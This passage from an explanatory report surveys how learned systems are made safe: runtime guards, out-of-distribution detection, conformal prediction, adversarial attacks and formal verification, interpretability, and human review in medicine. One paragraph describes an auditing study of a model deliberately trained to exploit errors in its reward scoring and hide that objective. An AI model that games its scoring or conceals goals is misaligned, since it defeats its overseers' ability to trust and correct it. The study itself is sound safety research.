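Other traffic complicates the rule further. A car following 30 m behind another would brake constantly if the monitor treated the vehicle ahead as stationary. If both are moving at 20 m/s and the one in front cannot brake harder than 6 m/s², a gap of about 13 m is enough. But the monitor then needs the other vehicle's speed and maximum braking rate.

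Designers must also decide when the network gets control back. If the monitor returned control as soon as the distance exceeded the threshold, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, and Nesti and colleagues warn that this can make a system unstable. A common solution is to require a larger margin for switching back, such as 60 m in this example.

Nesti and colleagues run the network and the safety functions on the same chip but in isolated compartments, so that a cyberattack on the network's software cannot disable the safe controller. The monitor can also switch to the safe controller if the network's output arrives late. They tested the design on a motorized pendulum that must balance upright and on a small rover with a camera and lidar. They report that the fallback helped prevent failures caused by the learned component, although both machines face much simpler conditions than a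 car in city traffic.

### Guards that depend on perception

The braking calculation works only if the monitor has detected the obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards use no machine learning and engineers can verify them. The drone meets this definition, but self-driving cars usually do not. Designers can sometimes make such a guard possible by changing the task. For example, a shuttle bus on its own isolated track does not need sophisticated perception.

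*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes an automated valet parking system with an emergency brake. The brake operates when the car's neural-network object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance. This protects pedestrians if the network detects them but another component steers the car toward them. If the network misses a pedestrian, the planned route and the emergency brake both fail, because they rely on the same incorrect description of the scene.

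Perception can also fail after the sensors have detected something. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the radar software classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. The lidar software then classified her as "other", and later as a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object and a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the car's software never determined where she was heading.

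A car traveling at 20 m/s covers 112 m in 5.6 seconds, more than twice the dry stopping distance in the earlier example. A guard that ignored the labels and tracked only the position of a solid object might therefore have had time to brake. Such a guard would also stop for harmless objects, and Bloomfield and Rushby say it would still be hard to show that its simpler perception was reliable. They add that Uber's method of combining sensors was particularly poor. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to assure their reliability either.

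### Combining imperfect layers

Developers can give the guard its own sensors, or a network with a different design and training data. If each of two perception systems misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. But Bloomfield and Rushby say developers have no feasible way to validate this independence and little reason to expect it. Some scenes are difficult for any system. If one pedestrian in 100,000 appears in a scene that defeats both networks, joint misses will be about 1,000 times as common as they would be if the misses were independent.

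A guard avoids this problem if engineers can verify it completely. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command on one occasion in 1,000, and engineers have good evidence for 99% confidence that the guard has no faults. A faultless guard works in difficult cases as well as easy ones, so an accident requires both a dangerous command and a faulty guard. The probability of an accident on any occasion is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The 99% confidence must also cover the guard's specification and the information it receives, so the argument suits the drone better than the car.

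Nuclear power stations combine both kinds of protection. One system runs the plant efficiently, another intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a highly assured system shuts it down if the others fail. The middle layer reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for cars. If the main network detects a cardboard box ahead and plans to drive over it, a conventional emergency system would detect an unidentified obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A separate safety network could change lanes earlier as a precaution, and the emergency brake would still be available if that network also failed.

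They also suggest using different emergency guards for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in heavy traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on highways. Another component would then have to recognize the current conditions reliably, but that should be easier than interpreting the whole scene.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A safeguard can check whether the input resembles the training data instead of checking what the network does. An out-of-distribution detector typically scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also produces more false alarms.

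The score often comes from the network's internal representation. As the National Academies point out, that representation contains only what the training task required, so it may leave out whatever makes an input new. More varied training data makes such gaps less likely but isn't guaranteed to cover every way future inputs could differ.

Testing a novelty detector is also difficult, because developers usually want to train the network on any new examples they collect, and those examples are then no longer new to it. The National Academies suggest withholding some kinds of novelty from training and measuring how detection improves as developers train on more of the others. This estimate still assumes that future novelties will resemble the known ones.

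*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022) sets out conditions under which a training procedure can produce a good detector of unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis. The detector must sort familiar inputs into their usual classes and put all others into one extra class. Detection is learnable if, with enough training examples, the detector's average loss gets as close as desired to the lowest loss that any detector of the chosen type could achieve. The same procedure must work for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

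Fang and colleagues prove that no procedure can do this if the combinations include all those in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's training X-rays are blurred, and half the images it later receives are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar images are all color photographs sent by mistake, the best detector rejects photographs, accepts blurred X-rays, and makes no errors. If they are all blurred X-rays of a new disease, a detector that accepts blurred X-rays would be wrong on half of all inputs. The best detector would then reject every blurred image and err only on the 5% of inputs that are blurred but familiar. The training data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help the hospital choose between the two detectors.

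Even without overlap, fully connected networks, a basic design, can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a small greyscale image can take so many forms that the result offers little practical reassurance. The theoretical results are more encouraging for images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every situation.

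These theorems concern matching the best possible detector, so they do not imply that detectors are useless. In the hospital example, a detector that rejected both photographs and blurred X-rays would be wrong for only 5% of inputs in either case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. But a developer who does not know which case applies may be unable to tell whether they have enough examples.

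Another option is to measure the operating conditions directly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance did this for the valet parking system by combining measurements of light, fog, rain and speed with evidence about the network to estimate how reliable it currently is. They also used simulated drives to learn the boundaries of the operational design domain. For one range of sun angles and headlight brightness, speeds up to 43.79 km/h fell inside the domain.

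Some of the learned boundaries look wrong. At speeds above 56.64 km/h in rain heavier than 1.84 cm an hour, one rule places the car inside its domain when visibility is 2,615 m or less, and another places it outside when visibility is better. An engineer would expect the opposite. The simulated drives may have contained few examples of these conditions, so the rules could reflect chance patterns. But unlike a network's weights, such rules are short enough for an engineer to read and correct before anyone relies on them.

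### Calibration and abstention

A system can also abstain, or withhold its answer, when it is too uncertain. A scan then goes to a radiologist, and a car slows down or stops. For abstention to work well, the system's confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. If it doesn't, developers can adjust it using cases outside the training data. The National Academies say this takes comparatively little data, but the data should resemble what the system will receive in use as closely as possible.

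When a network's confidence is calibrated, a hospital can weigh the harm of an error against the burden of having a radiologist read the scan. If the hospital considers an error 50 times as bad as a referral, the network should refer any scan it has more than a 2% chance of getting wrong. Whether the referral helps then depends on the radiologist.

Knowing why the system is uncertain is also useful. The National Academies distinguish between uncertainty from too few training examples, which more data can reduce, and uncertainty from other causes, such as a noisy sensor. For example, if a corner blocks a car's view, more training will not reveal what is around it, but moving forward slowly might.

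### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee even if the network's confidence is poorly calibrated. It produces a set of answers, rather than just one, that should include the right answer with a chosen probability. For example, if a network labels chest X-rays "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" and a hospital accepts sets that omit the right label 5% of the time, the sets should include the right label for 95% of X-rays.

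1. The hospital collects 999 labeled scans that nobody used to train the network. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each scan, it calculates a score equal to one minus the probability that the network gave to the right label. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as its threshold. The position comes from (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950.
4. For each new scan, the set includes every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, this means every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

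If the network gives "pneumothorax" a probability of 0.93 and the other label 0.07, the set contains only "pneumothorax" and the software can report it. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the set contains both labels and the scan goes to a radiologist.

The proof relies on the new scan coming from the same source as the calibration scans. Its score is then equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 positions when all the scores are sorted together. The set contains the right label whenever the new score falls in one of the first 950 positions, which happens 95% of the time. Ties do not weaken this guarantee. It holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network produces more sets with both labels, which always contain the right one but don't help the doctor identify it.

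The 95% is an average over all new scans and all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With any one calibration set of 999 scans, the long-run rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. More seriously, the average can hide a group of patients for whom the prediction sets are often wrong.

The error rate can also be higher among the scans that the software handles on its own. Suppose the overall error rate is 5%, and 200 of 1,000 scans receive both labels and go to a radiologist. The 50 expected errors must all fall among the other 800, so the error rate for the software's definite answers is 6.25%. Hospitals that want a guarantee for those answers need to set a separate target for them.

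Conformal prediction also fails after a distribution shift, because new scans no longer resemble the calibration cases. A hospital that buys a new scanner can recalibrate with images from it, but someone first has to notice the change. The simple program that checks the scanner's name would help detect it.

### Guards in law and finance

Some of the best safeguards for text and financial decisions are conventional programs that check the finished result. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it does not matter how an AI system produced a plan or software if an independent, well-verified tool can confirm that the result is acceptable.

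In law, a guard could look up every citation in a database and block the draft if the case name, volume and page do not match a real decision. It could also search the decision for each quotation. Together, these checks might have caught almost three-quarters of the errors in LawDistrict's analysis of court filings. They would not catch a misgrounded citation, in which the case is real but does not support the claim. A guard could use another language model to look for those, but both models might misread the case in the same way.

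A lender could similarly check the reasons for a credit decision. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a system refuses a loan but reports that it would have approved one if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A conventional program could compare this explanation with the lender's written policy and reject the decision if they conflict. But the explanation may be misleading, since people can manipulate such systems to give acceptable reasons. The lender could also run the same application with a different race or sex and see whether the decision changes, but this will miss discrimination that works through a related detail, such as a zip code.

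In trading, an exposure limit is closer to the drone's boundary. A program adds up what a fund already holds and blocks any purchase that would take its position in one company's shares above, say, $10 million. If the fund buys without borrowing and never puts more than $10 million into those shares, it cannot lose more than that on them, however bad the network's forecasts are. A similar limit on Zillow's stock of unsold homes would have reduced its losses without improving its price forecasts.

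A safeguard that automatically sells shares after a loss protects the fund that uses it, but not necessarily the market. Funds with such safeguards could set off the same chain of sales as funds with similar forecasting models, even if each safeguard worked as intended.

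## Proving properties of a network and inspecting how it works

Some safeguards, such as an exposure limit, protect a fund without anyone examining its forecasting network. Engineers can also examine the network itself, by proving that its output stays within stated limits or by studying how it reaches its answers. A proof can cover the worst case, as safety engineers want, but only for properties that someone can state mathematically.

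### Adversarial examples

Much of the research on proof responds to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. An attacker with a copy of the network can find them using the same calculus as its developers. In training, the computer keeps the photograph fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the photograph to increase it:

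x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; w), y))

The attack changes every number in the photograph by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because a network adds up so many inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier multiplied each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and added up the results. Changing one color value by 8/255 (about 0.03) would move the total by 0.0003. Changing all of them by that much in the worst direction would move it by 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.02, which is why ordinary camera noise does much less damage than an attack.

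RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how well image classifiers resist attack. It runs a standard combination of four attack methods and reports robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that a network still labels correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed the 186 models on the leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 75.28% when the attack may change each color value by up to 8/255 of its range. The 98 models tested this way average 87.49% on unaltered photographs and 53.44% under attack. On ImageNet, where the attack may change each value by only half as much, 30 models average 73.12% and 46.69%.

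Most of these models resist attacks because of adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the network as it learns and teach it the right answers for them. This usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. The best standard CIFAR-10 classifier is 99.5% accurate, and the most robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Part of that difference comes from the networks' designs. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than standard networks of the same or a similar design. A hospital that does not expect anyone to tamper with its scans may reasonably prefer a standard network.

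Robust accuracy is also an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because a better attack might fool the network on photographs where this one failed. Researchers need a proof to rule that out.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets a specification for every input in a stated set. For an image classifier, the usual specification is local robustness. Given a photograph x and a distance ε, the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every x′ for which

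|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every color value i

The verifier cannot try these images one at a time because there are too many. A simple alternative is to calculate with intervals, which give the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could take.

Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output. (A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its non-linear function here replaces negative numbers with zero.)

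h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The network reports a stop sign if y is positive. For the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and y is 1. To check every input within 0.1 of this one, the verifier proceeds layer by layer:

1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. h₁ therefore lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. The lowest possible y is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the highest is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

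Since y is always positive, the verifier has proved that no change of up to 0.1 can make the network miss the sign.

With a distance of 0.3, the same method fails. h₁ could be as low as 0.9 and h₂ as high as 1.1, so the lower bound on y is −0.2. But the true minimum of y in this range is 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.7, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 1.3.

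The verifier can solve this problem by splitting the range. If x₁ is between 0.7 and 1, h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 0.8, so y is at least 0.1. If x₁ is between 1 and 1.3, h₁ is at least 1.2 and h₂ is at most 1.1, so y is at least 0.1. Together, these bounds prove the property for the whole range.

Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph would create 2^3,072 cases, a number with 925 digits. Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs instead of recording only its lowest and highest values. In the first calculation, both neurons are always positive, so y simplifies to 2x₂ and the verifier gets the exact range of 0.8 to 1.2. The leading tools combine this method with selective splitting and run it on graphics processors. On some problems, they still run out of time before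 determining whether the property holds.

### How far verification has come

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. For each problem, a tool is given a network and a property, and must prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182.

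Researchers chose the competition's problems to be challenging but manageable, and many involve small networks, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often verification would succeed on commercial systems. One well-known set of problems uses networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers, which are related in design to large language models, have fewer than 80,000 weights each. Their developers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

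Robustness is still expensive to prove even for networks trained to make it easier. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, for which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per photograph. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the network is right and the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. These are the results for the narrower network of each pair:

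| Photographs and permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At a distance of 8/255, the top model on RobustBench withstands known attacks on 75% of photographs, while this network is provably robust on only 35%. A developer who wants proof at that distance must currently accept a network that mislabels more than 40% of unaltered photographs.

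A proof also depends on the verifier, which is a complicated program. The organizers recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the winner. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network. The organizers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check. Users would then have less need to trust the verifier, and this may become more important as AI writes more of this software. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool in two months with an AI coding assistant, though the organizers list no incorrect results for it.

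Local robustness also does not show that the original answer was right. A pneumothorax classifier that relied on chest drains could still be proved robust, because changing each pixel very slightly does not remove a drain. And each proof covers only images very close to one photograph. A car's next camera frame will almost never be within 8/255 of a test photograph at every pixel, so proofs about the test set do not apply to it. The car could in principle run the verifier on each new frame, but it can't wait minutes for a result.

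The permitted changes are also artificial. *Science of Safe AI* says that disturbances in practice come from rain, fog or people altering a scene, whereas researchers mostly study small, bounded changes to pixels. Fog can change every pixel by far more than 8/255 and still leave a pedestrian plainly visible to a human driver.

### Checking every input: Safety Nets

If a network has few enough possible inputs, engineers can test them all. Christensen and colleagues did this in August 2026 for simplified versions of ACAS X, a new generation of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. ACAS X advises pilots using a huge precomputed table of the best maneuver for each situation. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can act as a compressed copy of the table, but it will make some mistakes.

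Their solution, called a Safety Net, stores those mistakes separately:

1. The developers train networks on every entry in the table. They do not hold back a test set, because the networks only need to memorize a known list.
2. They run the networks on every entry and compare the advice with the table's.
3. They store the correct advice for each entry that a network gets wrong.
4. In flight, the system looks for the current situation among the stored corrections. If it finds a match, it uses the stored advice, and otherwise it uses the network's.

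The horizontal system, which tells pilots to turn left or right, consists of 40 networks with 53,792 possible inputs each. On average, the networks gave the right advice for 99.65% of inputs, which leaves about 7,500 corrections in total. The vertical system has nine networks with 4,053,465 inputs each. They were right for 97.77%, which leaves about 800,000 corrections. With corrections included, the horizontal system takes up about 5 megabytes and the vertical system about 223, so both would fit on current hardware.

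Together, the networks and corrections match the table at every point. A less well trained network would need more corrections and more memory, but it would be just as safe. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net completely satisfies the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's call for generalization bounds, because every input has been tested.

That argument holds only on the grid of points in the table. The horizontal system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about one every 9 degrees. If the real direction falls between two values, the system uses the nearest. The guarantee doesn't establish that the advice for that value is right for the actual position, or that the table itself is right. An earlier version of the method used formal verification to cover the regions between points, but only for part of the horizontal system. The simplified systems also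 leave out much of what ACAS X must handle. In the horizontal one, for instance, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a version covering the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion inputs per network.

A computer could still check 1.2 billion inputs, but it couldn't check every possible image. Even a 10-by-10 image whose pixels are each either black or white has 2^100 possible versions. At 20 microseconds each, roughly the time the horizontal system takes on an ordinary processor, checking them all would take about 800 million billion years. A passage of text only 20 tokens long, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has even more possible versions, about 10^94.

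The other obstacle is that a Safety Net needs the right answer for every input, which faster computers would not provide. ACAS X already had a table of right answers, and the network was only a way to store it in less memory. Nobody has such a table for street scenes or legal questions.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Verification has the same difficulty in a less obvious form. To prove that a car's network detects every pedestrian, an engineer would have to prove a statement such as

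for every image x, if Pedestrian(x) is true, then f(x; w) reports a pedestrian

The verifier can calculate f from the weights, but nobody knows how to define Pedestrian(x) in terms of pixels. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) observes that people use machine learning in safety-critical systems partly because they cannot program the function directly. The specification is therefore missing for the same reason people use a network, and better verifiers will not supply it.

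Local robustness can be specified without defining "pedestrian", because the specification starts from a photograph that a person has already labeled. If the photograph shows a pedestrian, so do all the images that differ from it imperceptibly. This covers very little of what "pedestrian" means.

Another approach is to use a second network to define the images. In one VNN-COMP problem set, an image generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier tries to prove that another network estimates the distance correctly for every setting within a small range. The problem is manageable because there are only five inputs, and the images can vary more realistically than a pixel limit allows. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a vehicle half hidden by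 snow if the generator never produces one. The specification is also wrong if the generator draws a vehicle at the wrong distance.

The competition's text problems have a similar gap. One set concerns small classifiers that recognize, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers generated reworded versions of each sentence, converted each to a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box, but not that every sentence with the same meaning falls inside it, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "the same meaning".

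Specifications are easier to write when each input has a clear meaning. Some VNN-COMP problems involve checking whether a network is monotonic, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. A lender could require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score if nothing else changes. This property would apply to all applicants within stated ranges, not just those in a test set. It would rule out one kind of absurd decision, but a network that satisfied it could still misjudge who will repay.

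Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for whole systems with learned components, and propose statistical guarantees instead. Statistical guarantees depend on the same assumptions about where the data come from that limit every test set.

### Models that people can read

A person may recognize a bad reason for a decision even when nobody can state the property to prove. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to follow. She distinguishes these interpretable models from explanations that a second program produces for an opaque model. An explanation that matched the network's behavior exactly could replace the network, but one that matches in only 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which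 cases those are.

Rudin's main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Courts in Florida used a score called COMPAS, whose maker kept the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a three-rule model that was about as accurate on the Florida data. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone can see what the model does, and a defendant can object to a rule or correct a mistake in the record.

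Luke Oakden-Rayner, the physician-researcher who led the study of hidden subgroups in chest X-rays, took a different view with Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They recommended basing trust in an individual system on thorough validation with patients from inside and outside the hospital, rather than on explanations. They agreed that current explanations of opaque networks can mislead. A heat map may show that the right part of a lung influenced a network's output, but not whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant. Doctors tend to assume that it used the feature they would have used. The three researchers still thought explanations could help find faults.

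DeGrave's team used heat maps in this way on the COVID-19 networks. The maps led the team to experiment with swapping the metal markers, but would have been much less reliable for justifying one patient's diagnosis.

The choice between Rudin's position and Ghassemi's depends partly on how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. For tables of meaningful data, the cost is often small. In 2015, Rich Caruana and his colleagues tested additive models on records of patients with pneumonia. Such a model calculates risk from a sum of separate curves:

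score = b + g₁(age) + g₂(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can plot each curve and see how that item affects the score. With some pairs of items added, the model predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest, a standard opaque method. In the model, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia, but the hospitals had treated these patients so intensively that more of them survived. A program that used this pattern to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Using the pattern would still have improved its score on an ordinary test set, because the pattern was real in the data.

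We have less reason to expect such a small loss of accuracy with images and language. A single pixel means nothing alone, so a sum of 3,072 pixel curves would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin points to image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, but a person still has to guess what similarity the network found. Her argument is therefore strongest for credit and weakest for driving, where developers have no simple model of comparable accuracy.

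### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders also have a legal reason to care about explanations. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation entitle applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that using a model too complex to explain does not excuse a lender from giving these reasons. That statement was guidance, but the Act and the regulation impose the duty and make no exception for complex models.

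With an additive model, the lender can find the reasons for a refusal by checking which items lowered the applicant's score the most. The reasons may be less clear for a network. Suppose it refuses an applicant only because she has both a short credit history and high debts, and would have approved her with either one alone. Removing either item would reverse the decision, so each could count as the whole reason. Explanation programs need a rule for dividing responsibility among the items, and different rules can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal.

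In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month, the court ruled that the company must explain in understandable terms how it used her data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive adds a right to an explanation and to human intervention when a lender assesses an applicant automatically, and sets November 20, 2026 as the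 date these rules start to apply.

None of these laws requires an interpretable model. A lender can use a network and generate reasons afterwards, the practice Rudin criticizes. An applicant who receives an inaccurate reason may pay off a debt that had little to do with the refusal.

### Looking inside a language model

Nobody knows how to make language models readable, so researchers try to identify what their internal numbers represent. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, such as passages about contract law.

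In a 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic tested whether such tools can reveal a hidden fault. One group of researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used during post-training. They then asked four other teams, who did not know what the fault was, to investigate. The three teams that had access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth could only put questions to the model and failed.

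This is evidence that access to a model's internals and data can help people find a fault before release. But the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result does not show how much inspecting the internals helped. The researchers had also planted the fault and told the teams that something was wrong. A company inspecting a new legal assistant would not know whether there was a fault to find and, with no equivalent of a verifier's proof, would not know when to stop looking.

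## Human review and the errors it misses

A hospital that cannot prove a network correct or follow its reasoning can still have a doctor check each result. Law firms and operators of driverless cars also rely on human review. It works if the reviewer notices the machine's errors, has time to act, and tends to make mistakes on different cases from the machine.

Suppose a program misses 5% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, and a radiologist who reviews its results catches 90% of those misses. Then 0.5% of the cancers go undetected. If the radiologist comes to trust the program and catches 40% of its misses, 3% go undetected, six times as many, even though the program hasn't changed.

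The catch rate can also be low because the program's misses are unusually hard to spot. If the radiologist finds 90% of ordinary cancers but only 40% of very faint ones, and half the program's misses are very faint, the catch rate is 65% and 1.75% of cancers go undetected. Reviewers also add errors of their own. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses 2% of the cancers that the program found adds 1.9 percentage points. With a 40% catch rate, the total is 4.9%, barely below the 5% that the program misses alone.

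In a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies note that recent studies cast doubt on whether doctors and software will catch each other's mistakes.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but in fact simulated by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

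| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. The simulated product was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. That could make the result too pessimistic, because the wrong suggestions may have been more extreme than a real product's. It could also make the result too optimistic, because radiologists who see fewer errors may stop looking for them.

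*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. Of the scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group had only a few readers, and a false alarm is easier to check than a miss because it points to a particular place on the scan.

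Software can also change how long people spend examining an image. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. Radiologists correctly cleared more healthy women, but the share of cancers they found fell by 7%. Warning people that a system is unreliable may not solve the problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even when they knew the system was unreliable.

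### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Reviewers also need to be able to find errors without help, a skill that may fade if they rely on software for much of the searching. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the software, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

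The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's detection rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before. But the trial took years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill, and a few inexperienced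 doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. Even a temporary effect would matter to a hospital that plans to leave its software on, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

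### Doctors working with language models

Trials of language models have had mixed results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 therefore failed to benefit from many of its correct answers, perhaps because they did not know how to prompt it or preferred their own first idea.

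In 2025, the same group reported a clearer benefit in a trial of 92 doctors deciding how to manage a patient's care. Those using GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher. That year, Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, a language model's recommendations on six cases. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors, who averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

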